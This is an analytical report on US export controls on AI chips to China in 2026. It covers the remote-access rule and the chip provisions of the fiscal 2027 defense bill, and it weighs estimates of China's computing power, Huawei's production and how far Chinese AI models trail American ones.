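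China objected to both the purpose and the reach of the rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But a week later, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban under the trade truce.

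### What Chinese companies can still rent

A Chinese company with 757 H100s, just below the limit, would need about five months to match the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The company could not train one of the largest models in any useful time, because a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the old framework controlled model weights, would take more than ten years at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed.

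A company could also rent from several operators. Ten unconnected data centers could each provide 700 H100s without reaching the limit. Training one model on all 7,000 would be hard, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". Running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites, since one server or a few can answer each user. So the rule restricts large-scale training more effectively than the use of models, as the 2023 chip thresholds did.

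Chinese companies could also gain access secretly through a customer in another country. For example, a reseller in Singapore could rent 2,000 H100s in its own name and pass the access on to a company in Shanghai. The operator would see an account, payments and network traffic, any of which the reseller could disguise. This may be easier to conceal than smuggling chips, which requires warehouses and trucks. But a customer using hundreds of chips around the clock is easy for the operator to notice, and the operator can ask what they are for.

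The control also covers only chips and servers above the 3A090 and 4A090 thresholds. An operator outside China could still rent out any number of H20s, which are much better at running models than at training them.

Chips inside the United States appear to be another gap. When a data center in Virginia buys servers from an American supplier, the sale involves no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. BIS has narrowed its 2009 position but not abandoned it, so a Chinese company renting those chips over the internet may still receive only a service. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would extend export controls to remote access.

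## Congress writes chip controls into the defense bill, 2025 and 2026

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS restrict almost any chip sale to China, but many members of Congress wanted controls written into statute because BIS can lift its own restrictions as easily as it imposes them. Between May 2025 and January 2026, BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion framework, suspended the Affiliates Rule and made it possible to sell H200 chips to China.

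On December 8, 2026, congressional leaders released a negotiated defense bill for fiscal 2027 that contained three export control measures. As of December 9, all three were still proposals, and neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text.

### What a statute changes

Even under a presumption of denial, BIS may grant a license. If Congress writes that BIS "shall deny" a license, officials lose that choice, and reversing the policy takes another act of Congress. The president also cannot offer the chips to Beijing in trade talks unless the statute includes a waiver.

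The computer provisions of the fiscal 1998 defense act required President Clinton to keep controls he would have ended, but they also stayed in force after the technology they were written for had become obsolete.

A president may also decline to enforce a statute, as Trump did in 2025 with the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. That would be harder with chips, because Nvidia would need a license and its lawyers would hesitate to rely on one that Congress had forbidden. Outsiders would still struggle to challenge such a license in court, because the main chip bill, as introduced, would put its ban in the part of the 2018 act that is exempt from ordinary judicial review.

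### The Gain AI Act

The first attempt was the Gain AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate added it to its defense bill in 2025, but the House left it out of its version. Microsoft supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*.

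The Business Times reported that Nvidia led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, with White House support, and that negotiators dropped it from the defense bill. The bill became law that December. A month later, BIS adopted much the same idea in its H200 rule, which requires exporters to show that a sale to China will not delay American orders. Banks counts this as a success for the act, but BIS can remove the condition at any time.

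### Three measures in one bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also has divisions on water projects and forests.

The table compares the chip measures with current BIS rules. The entries on remote access and chipmaking tools follow former State Department official Chris McGuire's account of the bill in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

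| Subject | Current BIS policy | Under the December 8 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China | Presumption of denial | BIS must refuse for at least 18 months |
| H200s for China | Case-by-case review, with a quota of half of American shipments | Licenses still possible; the quota becomes law |
| Remote access | License for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies above a set limit | The Commerce Department must require a license for remote access |
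| Location of exported chips | No general duty to verify it | Companies must track their chips |
| Foreign chipmaking tools | Most exports from 33 countries exempt from the 2024 direct product rules | No US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can still buy |

### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act is meant to stop the administration from extending its H200 policy to stronger chips. Banks introduced it in the Senate in April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate version divided chips into two classes (US Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

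"Covered" chips would need a license. They included everything under 3A090, plus any data center chip that read memory at 1,400 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. "Restricted" chips were the strongest, and BIS would have to refuse every application to sell them to a country of concern. A chip was restricted if it met any of these tests:

- Its TPP was 21,000 or more.
- Its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density was 21 or more.
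- It first went on the market after January 1, 2026, and its TPP and density reached the ordinary 3A090 thresholds.

The table applies these tests to four chips. The third is a hypothetical chip that Nvidia could sell, with one die instead of the B200's two. Each die is roughly 800 square millimeters. In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance.

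| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment under the April 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | License needed, because it reads memory at 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | License needed |
| Half of a B200 | 18,000 | About 22.5 | Banned |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 22.5 | Banned |

The half-size chip would pass both performance limits in the January 2026 rule, which has no density test. BIS could therefore license it for China once Nvidia had sold enough of them in the United States. The April bill would have banned it under both its density test and its third test, which covered new products. The third test would also have made it pointless to design a new training chip for China just under the 21,000 limit.

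The drawback was that the thresholds would have been hard to change. BIS could not have changed them until two years after giving Congress a national AI strategy that the bill required. It would then have needed a majority vote of the Operating Committee, whose chair usually decides alone.

The April bill would also have tightened controls on weaker chips. It would have canceled every existing license for covered chips going to companies in China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, including those for any of the 879,000 chips BIS had approved by May that had not yet shipped. Until two weeks after it delivered the strategy, BIS would have had to reject new applications within one business day. After that, it would have had to send each proposed license to Congress 30 days before approving it and certify, among other things, that the buyer did not support China's military. The clause banning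 restricted chips had no waiver.

In June Representative Brian Mast proposed adding similar text to the House bill, with a way for Congress to block individual licenses. Under his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), BIS could not issue a license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supported this approach, noting that Congress has reviewed arms sales the same way since 1976. But a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one.

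The negotiated version is much closer to existing policy. Banks's summary, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), describes the ban on the strongest chips as affirming Trump's policy and extending it for at least 18 months. The April ban had no end date. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the 18 months would end in June 2028, almost seven months before his term ends. BIS could then decide for itself again, unless Congress had extended the ban.

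For less advanced chips, the bill would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports will not reduce American supply, take up foundry capacity, break existing end-use rules or give unauthorized users remote access. Under the January rule, the exporter makes most of these promises. If the department made them instead, Congress could hold an official responsible for any that proved false. The bill would also forbid blanket approvals.

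RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) quotes the clause that caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to US customers. It lists China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among the countries of concern. The April bill named Cuba but not Belarus, though the secretary of state could have added Belarus.

The fate of the vote on individual licenses is less clear. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the package as giving Congress power over advanced chip exports, but Banks's summary mentions only certifications and does not mention canceling existing licenses. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) listed nearly the same provisions in July, so most of the softening probably happened before then.

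The ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. It would mainly prevent Trump from reversing that policy.

### Remote access

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which is separate from the package of three bills. The act would let BIS control remote access to a chip in the same way as an export.

The defense bill contains a similar provision. According to McGuire, it would make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to AI chips. In one respect that goes further than the separate act, which would only allow BIS to do so.

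If the November 2026 rule would satisfy the requirement, Congress would mainly be preventing BIS from repealing that rule. But a requirement that covered remote access itself could also reach chips rented inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address chip diversion, which existing rules forbid but BIS has trouble detecting. His version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, before export to any country. Software-based verification would have met the requirement. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with.

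Shepardson and Freifeld describe the December measure more broadly, as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A company can track chips through sales records, site visits or signed replies from the chips themselves, and sales records are much easier to fake than signed replies. BIS has only suggested such checks, and Nvidia's location software is optional, so even a modest requirement would go beyond current practice. It would do little about smuggled chips already in China.

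### The Match Act

The Match Act targets the differences between American and allied controls on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. The original 2026 bill would have given allied governments a limited time to adopt similar rules before the United States applied its own to their companies.

McGuire said negotiators had softened the bill, but it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. That would probably require BIS to narrow the exemption it gave 33 countries in December 2024. A Dutch machine containing a chip made with American tools could then need US permission even if the Dutch government allowed the sale. Some of ASML's machines are likely targets, since The Business Times names the company among those lawmakers want to restrain.

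The bill would also press allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese fabs, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Servicing may matter more than new sales, because the tools Chinese companies have stockpiled need parts and maintenance for as long as they run.

The bill would reduce foreign rivals' advantage over American toolmakers, but a new round of controls would also give the American companies' Chinese customers another reason to switch to Chinese suppliers. Allied governments object that Washington would be overruling their licensing decisions.

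### The December 3 hearing and the politics

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, after weeks of questions about Megaspeed and his relationship with one of its former executives. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. Huang denied sharing sensitive information. He told senators that China should be able to buy older generations of American chips so that it stays dependent on American technology.

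Banks called the hearing the most bipartisan he had ever taken part in and said it showed why Congress had to act immediately, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). But the hearing can't have been decisive on its own, because before it began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had already given the three bills the last approval they needed, and lawmakers had planned since July to put them in the defense bill. The wider scandal probably did more, by making it politically risky to side with Nvidia.

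Banks also cited a Reagan Institute survey, saying that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. On the question closest to that claim, 57 percent supported strictly limiting sales of the most advanced chips and 36 percent were opposed. The higher figure, 64 percent, was the share who said chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage first.

The main domestic objection was that chip controls did not belong in a defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for leaving them out to avoid harming the AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The White House had helped defeat the Gain AI Act a year earlier, but the negotiated Overwatch Act requires less of it. The bill bans Blackwells but still permits H200s, which is compatible with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that older Nvidia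 chips needed no further restrictions.

China objected in July, when the three bills were about to enter the Senate version of the defense bill. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Where the bill stood

The defense bill was harder to pass than usual this year. The House passed its version on July 22 by only 216 to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. Both disputes were mainly about the war in Iran, not chips (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voting bill that Trump wanted, and he had said he would sign nothing else until he received it.

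The December text had better prospects in the Senate because the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released it together. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up on December 9, and the full House could vote that week. The chip measures would become law only if the Senate then passed the same text and Trump signed it.

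## What the controls have changed in China and the United States

By most estimates, Chinese companies have between 5 and 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, yet their best models have usually trailed American ones by less than a year. In December 2026, lawmakers who wanted stricter chip controls could cite China's shortage of computing power, while their opponents could cite the quality of its models.

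### How much computing power China has

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3.

ChinaTalk's article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published soon after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, has the most detailed count, covering both chips in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

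| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The first and third rows rest mainly on company reports and sales data, and the other two on simulations that include a guess at what has gone undetected. A second writer worked backward from the computing power that Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods have such wide margins of error that it could be luck.

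The legal purchases also show how much the early thresholds let through. About 400,000 of the 460,000 came from chips that manufacturers had adapted to the rules, namely the A800, the H800, the H20 and AMD's MI308X. These chips and the smuggled and rented ones together account for almost 1.9 million, so about two-thirds of China's computing power came through gaps in the controls. In November 2026, Grunewald put the smuggled and rented share alone at almost half, close to the 52 percent in ChinaTalk's count.

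Rented chips are the most uncertain part of China's computing power. King calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could give China over 60 percent more computing power than it owns.

Other estimates look lower because they measure ownership or sales and exclude rentals. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share was falling. That estimate counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

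### Huawei's output and its limits

Huawei is China's largest AI chip designer. In a report on the company's plans, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's 2026 output would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

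Outsiders had underestimated Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, four times Kessler's forecast of at most 200,000. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, had called an assumption of 800,000 "very aggressive". Even with that assumption, it calculated that the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

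High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that BIS restricted in December 2024, now limits Huawei most. Epoch AI divides the 2026 output as follows:

| Processor | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from a stockpile, plus some smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

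Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, before the control took effect. Each Huawei 910C processor uses eight, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million processors before losses, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, although the memory maker CXMT is expanding rapidly. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are speculative, inferred partly from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

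The other production problem is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger:

Yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. The same defect rate would give yields of about 18 percent for the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's 910C and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimeter dies in its 950. The 70 percent is an assumption, since SMIC does not publish its yields, but the comparison suggests why Huawei moved to smaller dies. At that defect rate, it would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

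Huawei's 950DT has only half the 8-bit speed of the H100, a chip from 2022, though it reads memory slightly faster. Software makes the difference larger. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so either DeepSeek or other Chinese companies would have to wait. Cottier and Bye estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), using satellite images and public documents, that Huawei's flagship data center, also in Inner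 Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How far behind the models are

The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match the best American score. From 2023 to late 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it also found that the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January.

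Some researchers see little or no gap between the top American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the difference at 2.7 percent. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report, rated China level with the United States and its allies in models but well behind in chips and cloud computing. A delay in months is a more useful measure for judging the controls, because their purpose is to preserve a lead and a few percentage points can represent a week's work or a year's, depending on the test.

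Model scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. A developer short of chips can use most of them to train one excellent model and then have too few left to run it for customers.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek acknowledged in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model that it had used less computing power for training than its leading rivals, and that its model knew less about the world as a result. A month later Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

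The newest accounts come from unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The new rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

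These accounts are believable but not neutral. A developer that has missed a deadline has reason to blame the US government, and Moonshot's forecast is about a complete loss of access, which the November rule does not impose.

Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of limited computing power. SemiAnalysis noted that they serve many users at once on each chip and divide the stages of answering a question among different machines. Z.AI says its newest model, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. Such methods reduce the controls' effect on China, but American companies can copy the ones that are published and apply them to far more chips.

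### What American and allied companies have lost

Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's annual filing for the year ending January 2025 shows $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including gaming and other products, or 13 percent of its total revenue. If China had still accounted for 13 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China would have been about $15 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for that quarter.

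The difference overstates the loss, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand and other customers bought many of the chips that China did not. The loss was more definite in 2025, when Nvidia had to write off its unsold H20s.

American chip companies' research spending has not visibly suffered. Nvidia spent $7.3 billion on research and development in its 2023 financial year and more than $18 billion in its 2026 one. Applied Materials, the toolmaker, raised its spending from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2025. They might have spent more with unrestricted access to China. In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, simulated a complete loss of Chinese sales and estimated that American chip companies would cut research spending by about 24 percent. That scenario is much more drastic than the present policy, and the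 estimate assumes that companies cut research when sales fall. During the AI boom, sales to other customers grew fast enough to prevent such cuts.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani and other economists, is better suited to measuring cause and effect. The economists matched BIS's lists of restricted Chinese companies with a commercial database of suppliers and customers. They then compared American suppliers of restricted Chinese companies with American suppliers of unrestricted ones, before and after the restrictions.

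The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, a combined loss of roughly $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell relative to the comparison group. Many suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted. The study found no sign that suppliers replaced their lost Chinese customers with ones in the United States or friendly countries.

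The study is now mainly useful as history, because most of its cases predate the 2022 chip rules and none reflects the later surge in demand for AI chips. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. The comparison group, suppliers of unrestricted Chinese companies, may have lost business too, since they also had reason to worry about new controls. If so, the true cost was higher than the study found.

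Compliance costs are even harder to find, because companies rarely report them separately. BIS officially estimates that submitting a license application takes about half an hour. At that rate, the 1,600 extra applications it predicted in 2022 would take exporters about 800 hours in total, less than half a year's work for one employee. That total excludes nearly everything expensive, such as classifying products, paying lawyers and waiting for an answer.

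Allied companies have had mixed results. ASML's sales rose from €28.3 billion in 2024 to €32.7 billion in 2025, and China still bought about a third of its machines. Samsung's profit fell steeply in the second quarter of 2025, which the company blamed partly on American limits on AI chips for China. The November 2026 rule has begun to hurt data centers in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cited reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop server shipments to four countries there and that banks had paused loans. The Business Times reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November. AI shares were also falling then, so the rule may not be the only cause.

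Chinese retaliation adds costs for companies that have nothing to do with chips, and no study discussed here includes those costs. The Asia Society said the controls had become a "two-way leverage contest" that could have lasting effects on commercial and military supply chains.

### Why the effect of one rule is hard to measure

Applied Materials' forecasts before and after the suspension of the Affiliates Rule give an unusually clean measure of how a single loophole affects one seller. In October 2025 the company told investors that the rule would cost it about $600 million in its 2026 financial year, around 2 percent of annual revenue. BIS suspended the rule the next month, and the company said it could make the sales after all.

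The controls' effect on China is harder to measure, partly because of stockpiles. Huawei's output nearly doubled in the second year of the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it still had foreign memory. Its production in 2025 and 2026 would therefore suggest that the control had failed, but production from 2027 onward will be a better test.

Buyers also move from one gap to another. When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese companies had more reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad. If a rule blocks the sale of 100,000 chips and buyers replace 60,000 of them by other means, the rule has reduced the supply by 40,000. Closing the second gap later will look especially effective, but part of that effect depends on the first already being closed.

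Several measures may also take effect together. The remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and four days later BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. American AI companies were strengthening their defenses against distillation around the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combination as an attack on both methods Chinese developers had relied on. If Moonshot's next model is late, any of these measures could be the reason.

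Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing companies. Suppose one Chinese developer did 70 percent of its training on rented foreign chips before November 2026 and another only 10 percent. American defenses against distillation should affect both, so if the first developer slowed much more than the second, the new rule would probably explain much of the difference. The comparison would require data on how much computing power each developer used and where, which the companies do not disclose.

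Finally, China was supporting its chip industry long before the 2022 rules. It created a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion, or $47.5 billion, in May 2024. The second was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. Spending was already growing quickly before the rules and may have accelerated after them. But three funds are too few to show a trend, and Huawei's troubles from 2019 onward could also have influenced the second fund.

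### Slowing China down or making it self-sufficient

People who favor the controls emphasize relative computing power. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes much of the growing gap between the two countries' chips to American and allied controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, mainly because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and Huawei cannot buy enough memory.

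Critics emphasize how fast Chinese industry is growing. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to build an independent technology industry, though it conceded that they had "undoubtedly bought time". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observed that Chinese chip production had accelerated as the controls tightened. It rightly called this a correlation, since Chinese demand for AI chips was rising steeply in the same years. The blog AI Central blamed Washington's repeated reversals, from which Chinese planners learned that they could not count on American chips even when a sale was legal.

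The two arguments are compatible, because Huawei can nearly double its output in a year and still make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The main disagreement for policy is whether stricter controls make China build its own industry faster. Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 show how much the answer matters. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies will have, including what they rent.

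| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips from American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in either column. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly, and looser ones would keep it slow, the United States would be five times ahead under either policy. With strict controls, it would also lose the Chinese market.

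One way to test whether the controls have helped Chinese suppliers gain ground is to compare technologies that the United States controls with similar ones that it does not. If the suppliers gain mainly in technologies that China cannot import, the controls are probably responsible. Subsidies and demand are the more likely explanation if gains are equally fast in both groups.

Most machines that bond layers of silicon together are outside the controls, so they provide some early evidence of whether China develops substitutes for equipment it can freely buy. Huawei wants to use these machines to stack circuits vertically because it can't make the circuits smaller. Chinese customers accounted for 27 percent of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of the machines, in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter, so they evidently still buy foreign equipment when they can. Yet the Chinese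 toolmaker Naura introduced its own version in March 2026, which suggests that China develops substitutes even for uncontrolled machines. Fear of future controls may have encouraged Naura, however, so the case doesn't settle whether China would have developed a substitute if there were no controls.

Huawei's production in 2027 and 2028 will be more informative. If it stays near 1 percent of Nvidia's once the foreign memory is gone, the controls will have held Huawei back for at least four years after BIS restricted memory. If it is several times higher without smuggled parts, the controls will have delayed Huawei for less time than Epoch AI expects. This would not prove that the controls caused the growth, but it would weaken the case for tightening them when doing so reduces American sales.

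Current evidence suggests that the controls have considerably slowed China's access to computing power but only slightly slowed the progress of its AI models. It is plausible that they have also sped up Chinese self-sufficiency, particularly in memory and chipmaking tools, but nobody has yet separated their effect from that of a policy Beijing had been pursuing since at least 2014.
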